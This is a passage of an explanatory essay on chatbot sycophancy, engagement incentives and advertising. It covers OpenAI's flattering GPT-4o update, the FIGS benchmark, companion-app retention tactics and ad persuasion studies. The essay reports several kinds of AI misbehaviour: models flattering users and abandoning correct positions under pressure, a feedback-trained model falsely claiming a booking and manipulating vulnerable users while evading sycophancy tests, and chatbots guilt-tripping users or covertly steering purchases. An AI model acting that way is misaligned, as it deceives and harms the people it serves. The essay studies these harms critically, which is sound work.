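Flattery did not make the other outcomes clearly worse. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version. Another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on two emails, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly. But writing a complaint about a pair of headphones is easy. On a technical problem, sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misunderstandings, according to an experiment by Bo and colleagues that Naveed and Fain cite.

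### Why agreement seems like good judgement

It can be reasonable to trust someone more because they agree with you. If a woman is fairly sure that a bill is wrong and an accountant agrees, the accountant's answer fits what she already knows.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A user is 80% sure that he is in the right. He thinks his assistant is equally likely to be a good judge, who gives the right verdict 90% of the time, or a useless one, whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss. A good judge would agree with him with probability:

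0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A good judge would agree with the user 74% of the time, and a useless judge half the time. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the assistant is a good judge from 50% to about 60% (0.74 ÷ 1.24), while disagreement lowers it to about 34% (0.26 ÷ 0.76). Even a perfectly logical user would trust an agreeable assistant more.

The user's mistake is failing to consider that the assistant might be a flatterer, which agrees every time. If he thinks it is equally likely to be a good judge or a flatterer, its agreement lowers the chance that it is a good judge from 50% to about 43% (0.74 ÷ 1.74).

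Many people seem to overlook the possibility that an assistant is flattering them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it only repeated their own views. The more objective they thought the AI was, the more its flattery changed their view of the conflict.

Assistants are better placed than feeds to benefit from this mistake. An assistant's agreement can look like a considered verdict because the user has told it his side of the story. A feed can also fill up with opinions he already holds, but the people who post them don't know his situation. None of these experiments included a feed, however, so they can't show how much of assistants' advantage in trust comes from flattery.

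### Users who notice flattery

Some people lose trust in an assistant when they realize it is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments found with search terms related to sycophancy.

Many users found constant praise annoying because it delayed the answer. Others worried that ChatGPT would approve of bad decisions or encourage people to cut themselves off from friends. About 9% of the discussions expressed serious concerns, though this is an estimate based on word lists rather than a reading of every comment.

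Users had also found ways to test for flattery. Some presented ChatGPT with an idea they knew was bad, or pretended to be a different person. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or reworded it and asked again. One user lost confidence after noticing that ChatGPT gave opposite answers at different times on subjects such as medicine and car repairs.

But users who were isolated, living with trauma or struggling with their mental health often valued a chatbot that took their side, so Noshin and colleagues argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. The same users could also be at greater risk, since people with little support elsewhere have fewer friends to tell them when a chatbot is wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite reports linking sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide, though we can't tell from such cases how common the harm is.

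The forum is a poor guide to how most people feel about flattery, because the search terms selected people who had noticed it. Someone who takes praise at face value has no reason to complain.

Too much friendliness may also make people trust flattery less. Noshin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agreement reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination inauthentic. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, informal style reduced the extra moral trust people gave to a flattering reply.

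### When is validation good advice?

An assistant should agree with a user who is right, and it can acknowledge that someone is upset without accepting their account of who is to blame. A test that counts all sympathy as flattery would reward assistants for being cold.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. In one of its examples, a team lead is angry with a colleague who missed a deadline and suspects the delay was deliberate. A good reply recognizes the frustration but explains that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A sycophantic reply agrees that the colleague did it on purpose. A cold reply corrects the claim and ignores the frustration.

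The researchers had a language model draft and refine 500 such scenarios, and tested eight models on them in September 2026. One model played the user, repeating requests or pushing back over five messages, and another judged the conversations. On one set of examples, the judge's scores matched human ratings at least as well as the human raters matched one another. The table gives the results for five of the eight models with ordinary instructions.

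| Model | Conversations with a sycophantic failure |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% |

Five of the eight models failed in about half or more of the conversations. About a third of the failures were severe, meaning that flattery changed the main point of the reply or returned after the user pushed back. The most common failure was dropping a sound position under pressure, without new evidence.

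Almost all the failures (94%) came after the assistant's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply, to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the models' replies also became colder. In the scenarios that tested sympathy, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth prevented most of this rise in failures on the four models tested, though the researchers had written those instructions to suit their own scoring rules.

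These results suggest that an assistant can avoid flattering people without scolding them. They may also help explain why participants trusted Naveed and Fain's objective assistant less, since instructions to be accurate can make a model less sympathetic as well as less agreeable.

### Have newer models stopped flattering?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most of those models are now old. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o unusually flattering.

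Some newer models seem to have improved. Anthropic reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. The company also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The test with accuracy instructions produced the same trade-off.

But the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues show that sycophancy was still common in September 2026. Their percentages can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because a ten-message conversation with a persistent user is a much harder test than a single question.

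The test results also overstate how often assistants flatter people in everyday use. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, which an ordinary question, such as how long to boil an egg, is much less likely to do. When a scenario had two versions, they generally kept the one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. That makes the test harder for every model and is especially unfair to DeepSeek's.

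The failures were most common in conversations about family, friends and social life, and least common in those about science and technology. Users who have found an assistant honest about code may therefore trust it too much when they ask about their family.

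## Are assistants designed to keep people coming back?

Assistants are, to some extent, designed to keep people coming back. OpenAI tracks how often people return to ChatGPT and has set targets for daily users. In April 2025 it released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, after a test in which people reportedly came back to that version more often. Longer conversations cost makers of assistants money, and there is less evidence that they try to prolong them, though some makers of companion apps clearly do.

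Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because its staff have talked to journalists and the company has published accounts of its own mistakes. Much less is public about the targets that Google or Anthropic set.

### How OpenAI released a flattering model

OpenAI once judged its work mainly by how impressive the technology was. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalls in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) that colleagues found this controversial. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

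By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. That month, its engineers built many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores with some users. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

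The claim about people returning daily comes from four employees. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that people in the test liked the update. It also lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure, but doesn't say that more people returned.

OpenAI says it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

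Before the release, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried out HH. One member told the reporters that it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, saying that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. In both accounts, the company put the test results ahead of its staff's doubts, a decision OpenAI calls "the wrong call".

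OpenAI's update to ChatGPT reached all users on Friday, April 25, and complaints began immediately. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI promised to add one and to block future releases over bad behavior even when A/B tests looked good. It said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

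None of this shows that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to flatter people, and the company had recently listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid. More likely, OpenAI rewarded answers people liked and chose the version they returned to, and this produced flattery because it helped with both. This is an inference, but it fits the accounts from OpenAI and the employees.

### The version that stayed

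The rollback did not get rid of the sycophancy. OpenAI said the restored version, called GG, gave "more balanced responses", but GG dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

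The reporters identified almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital treatment. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose case led to a lawsuit, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his life in April. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested calling a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family.

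The HH version of GPT-4o was available to everyone for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that lasted weeks or months. If GPT-4o contributed to those crises, GG and earlier versions must have played a larger part.

These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some of them would have been ill anyway, and the estimate doesn't compare them with people who don't use chatbots.

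The small percentages help explain how an A/B test could miss serious harm. In a test with 100,000 people, 0.07% is 70 people. Even if all 70 got worse, the average rating would hardly change. If they also came back more often, the return rate would rise slightly, which would look like a small improvement.

### When OpenAI took GPT-4o away

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, and removed the older model without warning. Reddit's ChatGPT forum filled with complaints, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some people had used GPT-4o for work, while others felt a personal loss, including one who said it had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to bring it back, and the company made it available to paying users.

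OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after a six-month reprieve, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company did so on February 13, though developers kept access.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, assumes 100 million daily users and so estimates that the 0.1% who chose GPT-4o were about 100,000 people. The 100 million is probably too low, since The New York Times puts ChatGPT's daily users in the hundreds of millions. The 0.1% is also a share of all users, including free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in twelve paid, as in late 2026, about 1.2% of paying users chose it.

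Some of these users built their own versions through the developer access. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, but that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

The protests also influenced the models that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is.

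### What a return visit measures

OpenAI explained its goals for ChatGPT in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5 came out. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

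OpenAI would differ from many feeds if it didn't try to increase the time people spend, but it tracks return visits, as social media companies do. OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement how it knows whether people have done what they came for, which is much harder to measure than visits.

People can return to a product because it is useful, like a dictionary, or because they find it hard to stop, as with cigarettes. Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant on 1,000 users each.

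| Why people came back the next week | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers had helped | 450 | 420 |
| They found it hard to stay away | 20 | 70 |
| Total | 470 | 490 |

Version B has the higher return rate, although it helped fewer people. The company sees only the totals unless it collects other information.

A good answer can reduce visits. A tenant who gets clear advice about a lease may not need an assistant again for a month, but may be back the next day if the answer was vague. Monthly returns are therefore probably a better sign of usefulness than daily ones for people with occasional questions. A company could learn more by asking users weeks later whether the advice worked and whether they wished they had used the assistant less.

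OpenAI's reported internal goals since the August statement are mostly about the number of users. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described these messages to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

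Later that year, Altman told staff in a memo to boost ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. These signals include the kind of one-click feedback that had contributed to the April update. Mint reports that using them had greatly increased daily users, and that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst side effects.

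OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was struggling with subscriber losses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources.

OpenAI has also been open about wanting people to use ChatGPT more. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents more frequent use as a sign of deepening adoption. Platformer argues that OpenAI will try to make everyone more dependent on its products for work, entertainment and browsing, even as it tries to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users. Depending on a tool for work isn't necessarily harmful, since people also depend on email, but it makes leaving harder, including for users who no longer trust the company.

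### Training a model on users' reactions

The GPT-4o episode had several possible causes, so it can't show what user feedback does by itself. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They further trained small, already safety-trained open models on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style chats and trip booking.

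The models learned to do whatever earned approval. A booking assistant learned to say it had made a booking when it hadn't, and a therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who responded well to encouragement. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, models could still learn to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An average over all users and most spot checks would therefore look fine.

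The researchers also added safety examples to the training and used another model to filter out bad replies. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the problem.

Another language model played the users, and the researchers deliberately made some of these users easy to manipulate. Real companies also use many rewards besides user approval. The experiment shows that a model can learn such behavior without anyone intending it, but it doesn't measure how often commercial assistants learn it.

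*DarkBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Esben Kran and colleagues, used 660 prompts to test 14 finished models from five companies for six "dark patterns", or designs that steer users against their own interests. One is "user retention", which the researchers define as trying to foster a sense of friendship with the user. Across all six patterns, the models showed the behavior being tested in 48% of conversations on average. Meta's Llama 3 70B did so in 97% of the conversations testing user retention.

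These figures are for models that are now old, and the researchers wrote the prompts to elicit the behavior. A chatbot that responds warmly when a lonely person asks to be friends may just be following the request. The benchmark can't show whether Meta wanted the model to keep people talking.

### Companion apps

Makers of companion apps have been more open about trying to keep people talking. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues describe experiments on Chai, an app where people chat with AI characters. They trained a second model on signals from users' behavior to predict which replies would keep a conversation going. The chatbot then wrote several possible replies, and the software picked the one that model scored highest.

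"Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users" (2023) describes a chatbot that generated several candidate replies and sent the one a second model rated most likely to keep the user talking. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. The underlying model, GPT-J, was weak even for its time, so some of the improvement may have come from filtering out dull or confused replies. The experiments didn't measure whether users were better off.

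Other apps pressure people as they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot replied with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss by leaving.

In later experiments with 3,300 American adults, these manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made some people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot seemed needy or controlling. A company that measures success by short-term message counts may therefore favour tactics that eventually drive users away.

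These results don't apply directly to assistants. A companion app sells a relationship, so a longer chat is closer to the product, whereas most people want an assistant to help them with something else. An assistant that ends its answer by offering to draft an email may prolong the conversation, but the offer is often useful.

OpenAI knew about the risks of companion apps before it had its own chatbot. In 2020 its technology powered Replika, whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Some staff thought this was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

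### Is heavy use harmful?

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a month-long study in late 2024 in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers, quoted in Nolan (2025), found that higher daily use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less socializing.

Researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how much to use ChatGPT, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. MIT Media Lab says that the correlations are not causal. It also reports that people with a stronger tendency to become attached in relationships were more likely to experience negative effects.

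The findings on voice are mixed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that voice made no difference, but OpenAI reports that voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and with worse outcomes after prolonged daily use.

A 2025 trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. People were most drawn to a chatbot that sought one moderately. A month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health, though they showed signs of still wanting to talk to the chatbot. This suggests that people may return to a chatbot that isn't doing them much good, and that it would look successful if judged by its return rate.

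To find out whether heavy use is harmful, researchers would have to change how much people use a chatbot. In a 2018 social media experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which slightly improved their well-being. Researchers could similarly pay heavy ChatGPT users to cut down. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues included a group with no assistant, but the other participants talked to theirs only every other day.

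### Features that resemble feeds

Several AI companies have launched products that show people things they didn't ask for.

| Feature | Resemblance to a feed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse | Daily cards on topics chosen by software | OpenAI is replacing it with scheduled tasks |
| OpenAI's Sora app | Stream of short AI videos | Closed in April 2026 |
| Meta's Vibes | Stream of short AI videos | In testing as a separate app in February 2026 |
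| Follow-up messages from Meta's AI characters | Chatbots that write first | In testing in 2025 |
| OpenAI's dots | Suggestions and actions without a prompt | Extended to Plus subscribers worldwide in December 2026 |

Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, sent some paying users five to ten cards a day on subjects from their past chats. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) noted that a card could also be an excuse to start a conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the software chose topics using saved memories, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, connected apps and news trends. Social media feeds pick posts in a similar way, but without a limit of ten.

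OpenAI is retiring Pulse and telling users to schedule a daily briefing instead. This gives users more control, because they have to ask for the briefing and say what it should cover. But the company is still pursuing unprompted help, as the expansion of dots shows.

Sora was much more like TikTok. OpenAI launched the app in September 2025 to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). OpenAI announced the following March that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when the company wanted to focus on fewer products. The app and website shut down on April 26, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. None of these accounts suggests that OpenAI closed Sora because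 it thought an endless video feed was bad for people.

Meta's Vibes began as a feed in the Meta AI app where people could scroll through and remix AI-generated clips. By February 2026, Meta was testing it as a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). Meta already knows how to sell advertising around short videos, so it has less reason than OpenAI to see such a feed as a distraction.

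The clearest written evidence of a retention goal comes from Meta's chatbots that send the first message. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes training guidelines, seen by Business Insider, which state that the project will provide value for users and "improve re-engagement and user retention." People create these chatbots as characters in Meta's AI Studio, so they are closer to companion apps than to assistants.

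Meta limited when its chatbots could message people first. Windows Report's *AI might not be your best friend* says a chatbot could do this only if the person had started a chat and sent at least five messages within two weeks, and it had to stop if the person didn't reply to its first follow-up. Stopping after one unanswered message would seem considerate in a friend, but the documents make clear that Meta also hoped people would answer.

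### Reasons to let people leave

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders during long sessions, asking whether it was a good time for a break. The idea came from the MIT study, but OpenAI put it aside for months. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some staff thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Users can dismiss the reminder by pressing "Keep chatting", and OpenAI has not said whether the reminders shorten sessions.

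OpenAI's release of GPT-5, a less validating model than GPT-4o, is stronger evidence of restraint. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns over long conversations. The MIT lab also found an improvement, but said the model still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots badly.

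If Turley was right that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, OpenAI made its product less appealing by making it safer. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from employees' descriptions of an internal message, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI also responded partly by making later models warmer, so it may have been willing to accept the loss of appeal only for a while.

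Long chats are expensive too. To write each reply, a model has to take account of the whole conversation so far. If every exchange adds the same amount of text, the total it has to process over n exchanges is proportional to:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2

In this simple model, ten exchanges take 55 units of processing and a hundred take 5,050, about 92 times as much. Companies avoid much of this processing by saving intermediate results and shortening old text, but a user who chats for hours still costs them more than one who asks two questions and leaves.

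A company that has no advertising and wants to report more daily users does best when visits are frequent but short, because longer visits cost more to serve. This fits OpenAI's statement that it tracks whether users come back, not how long they stay, though the company has not given cost as its reason.

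## How does advertising in chatbots affect trust?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. So far, there is little public evidence that the ads have changed the chatbot's answers or made users trust it less. OpenAI promises not to allow ads in the answers themselves. In experiments with chatbots that did include ads in their answers, people often missed the ads, and they trusted the chatbot less when the ads were disclosed.

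### From a last resort to a billion dollars

Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told a Harvard audience in May 2024 "I hate ads" and called them a "last resort" for OpenAI. The company announced ads twenty months later. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the test began on February 9 with logged-in American adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan.

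By late March the ads were earning an annualized $100 million, although they had reached fewer than a fifth of eligible users, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on August 31, reports that the rate reached $1 billion less than 200 days after the launch and that tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform by then. An annualized rate projects recent sales over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads. By late October it was selling ads in 89 countries.

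Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's business. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion amounts to $40 billion a year, so $1 billion a year from ads would be about 2.5% of the total, compared with almost 98% at Meta. But OpenAI's goals are $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). A company can easily turn down some ads when they supply 2.5% of its revenue, but OpenAI would find that much harder if it reached its 2030 goal.

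### From a conversation to a sponsored card

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to soundproof a bedroom. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and looks for ads that might match. A language model trained for the job then interprets the chat and selects candidate ads.

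Other software checks candidate ads for eligibility, relevance and engagement, and removes any that break the rules or have used up their budget. An auction picks the winner and sets the price. The system can still drop the winning ad if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise, the ad appears below the reply as a labelled card, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, but doesn't give the formula. In the standard version:

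score = bid × relevance

price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a curtain shop bids $5 per click and has a relevance of 0.2, while a maker of acoustic panels bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.5. Multiplying bid by relevance gives scores of 1.0 for the shop and 1.5 for the panel maker. The panel maker wins despite its lower bid and pays $2 per click, which is the shop's score divided by the panel maker's relevance (1.0 ÷ 0.5). An advertiser therefore can't easily use a high bid to get into conversations where its product doesn't fit.

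Advertisers describe suitable conversations in short "context hints", which help match ads to chats but don't guarantee a place in any particular one. OpenAI can also change an ad's headline, resize its images and translate its text to make it more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

In October OpenAI announced a larger visual ad format, which it planned to test in the United States. The ads would appear while people wait for ChatGPT to create an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they will be labeled and kept separate from the user's image. People may find that separation harder to notice when the ad and the image they requested both show products on the same screen, so the label matters more here than it does beside text.

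### How often do ads appear?

Marketing companies have counted ads in ChatGPT, but in different ways.

| Published in 2026 | What was counted | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|
| June | More than 400,000 responses | 13% overall, from 6.7% for games to 17.8% for home and garden |
| August | Commercial queries | About 25% |
| September | Video gaming chats, US desktop users | 47% |

The June figures come from *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026), the August figure from Deda, and the September figure from *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026).

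Games had the fewest ads in June, yet almost half of gaming chats had one in September. Part of the difference may come from counting chats instead of responses. If each response has a 6.7% chance of carrying an ad, independently of the others, the chance of at least one ad in a chat with nine responses is:

1 − 0.933⁹ ≈ 46%

Ads have probably become more common too, since OpenAI was adding advertisers all summer.

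In the August study by the marketing software company SE Ranking, 14.35% of ChatGPT ads had no connection to the topic of the prompt, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. The share was above 50% for prompts about relationships and for prompts about news and politics. Irrelevant ads may annoy people, but they also suggest that the system is less able to exploit what people say than critics fear.

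### What do advertisers see?

Advertisers on ChatGPT receive totals for views, clicks, spending and purchases. OpenAI says they can't see users' chats, memories or personal details. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, advertisers also can't see the queries that OpenAI's software writes to match ads to a chat, and the company doesn't plan to report on individual prompts.

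A click on an ad can reveal to an advertiser what a user has been discussing with a chatbot. A shop could aim one ad at new parents and another at people moving house, and put a different tracking code in each link. Anyone who arrives through the first link has probably been talking about a baby, though the shop can't be sure, because its targeting hints don't fully control where the ads appear.

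Advertisers can also send OpenAI data about what people do on their websites, including purchases, so that OpenAI can measure which ads work. A user who thinks only about what ChatGPT shares with advertisers may overlook this.

### Could an advertiser buy a better answer?

The most obvious way ads could damage trust in a chatbot is by letting advertisers pay to influence its answers. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads won't influence answers. According to EconoTimes, the ad system runs on separate services, models and code.

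Before the launch, OpenAI staff discussed having models favour sponsored content, so that a question about mascara might bring up an ad for the cosmetics chain Sephora. The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses* attributes this to a report by The Information. The discussion is not evidence that OpenAI ever used the idea.

Outsiders can check whether ads are labelled, where they appear and which topics they appear beside. But *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that they can't rule out a subtle bias toward certain products, because they can't inspect how OpenAI trains its models.

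A large bias toward advertisers could show up in how often a chatbot cites them. MediaPost reports that when an ad appeared, ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source 3.63% of the time, compared with 11.53% for Google's AI Mode. ChatGPT's low figure gives no sign that advertising makes the chatbot more likely to cite a company, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT cited the same companies before they advertised.

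A better audit would ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising, on plans with and without ads. Researchers would need about 3,800 independent answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of answers that mention the brand. They would also need to compare the brand with others that didn't advertise, because a new model or a good review could change the recommendations.

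OpenAI is developing outside evaluations with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two companies that check ads for marketers. These pilots will examine whether ads stay out of unsuitable conversations, which is useful, but they won't test whether the chatbot's answers are independent of advertising.

Users may also find it harder to tell ads from answers. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the business. OpenAI can keep its promise about ChatGPT's own answers while users talk to a second chatbot that is used to sell them something.

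### When the ad is inside the answer

In an online experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalized ads into some of its responses, a practice OpenAI's rule forbids. The ads appeared with or without a disclosure.

Even with the disclosure, 49.15% of participants noticed no ads. That percentage is consistent with 29 people out of a group of 59, about a third of the sample. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 62%. Participants generally noticed that the chatbot mentioned products but didn't necessarily see this as advertising. Very few clicked on the disclosure.

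Study participants found chatbot responses with undisclosed ads more credible and helpful than responses without ads. When the ads were disclosed, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Participants who learned about the ads described advertising in responses as deceptive and manipulative, partly because an assistant is supposed to be on the user's side.

A company that hid its ads could therefore gain trust for a while and lose it when users found out. The loss might be larger with a real product, because people would wonder which earlier answers advertisers had paid for. However, the experiment was small, and its chatbot is now at least two years old.

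In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

When people used a search engine that gave sponsored books better positions, 22.4% picked one, hardly more than the 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference. When an AI assistant tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Most people didn't notice the persuasion, and labelling the books "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce its effect.

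Choosing an e-book carries little risk, and people may resist persuasion more when choosing a mortgage. The result also doesn't apply to an ad card shown below an independent answer. But it suggests that the rule against letting ads influence answers protects users much more than labeling ads does.

### Longer chats and more shopping

Ads also give a company a reason to prolong conversations or steer them toward things people can buy. OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and I know of no evidence so far that ads have changed that.

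A rough calculation shows the size of the incentive. Suppose 13% of responses carry an ad and people click on 0.91% of ads, a rate that The State of Brand attributes to Adweek. OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. At $4, the average income per response is:

0.13 × 0.0091 × $4 ≈ $0.005

That is about half a cent, and probably less, because winners usually pay less than they bid. OpenAI doesn't publish what a response costs, so it is unclear whether an extra response makes or loses money.

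Steering chatbot conversations toward products may be more profitable than prolonging them, because most ad campaigns now use bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases. For example, two questions about garden furniture could bring in more revenue than an hour of conversation about the Roman Empire.

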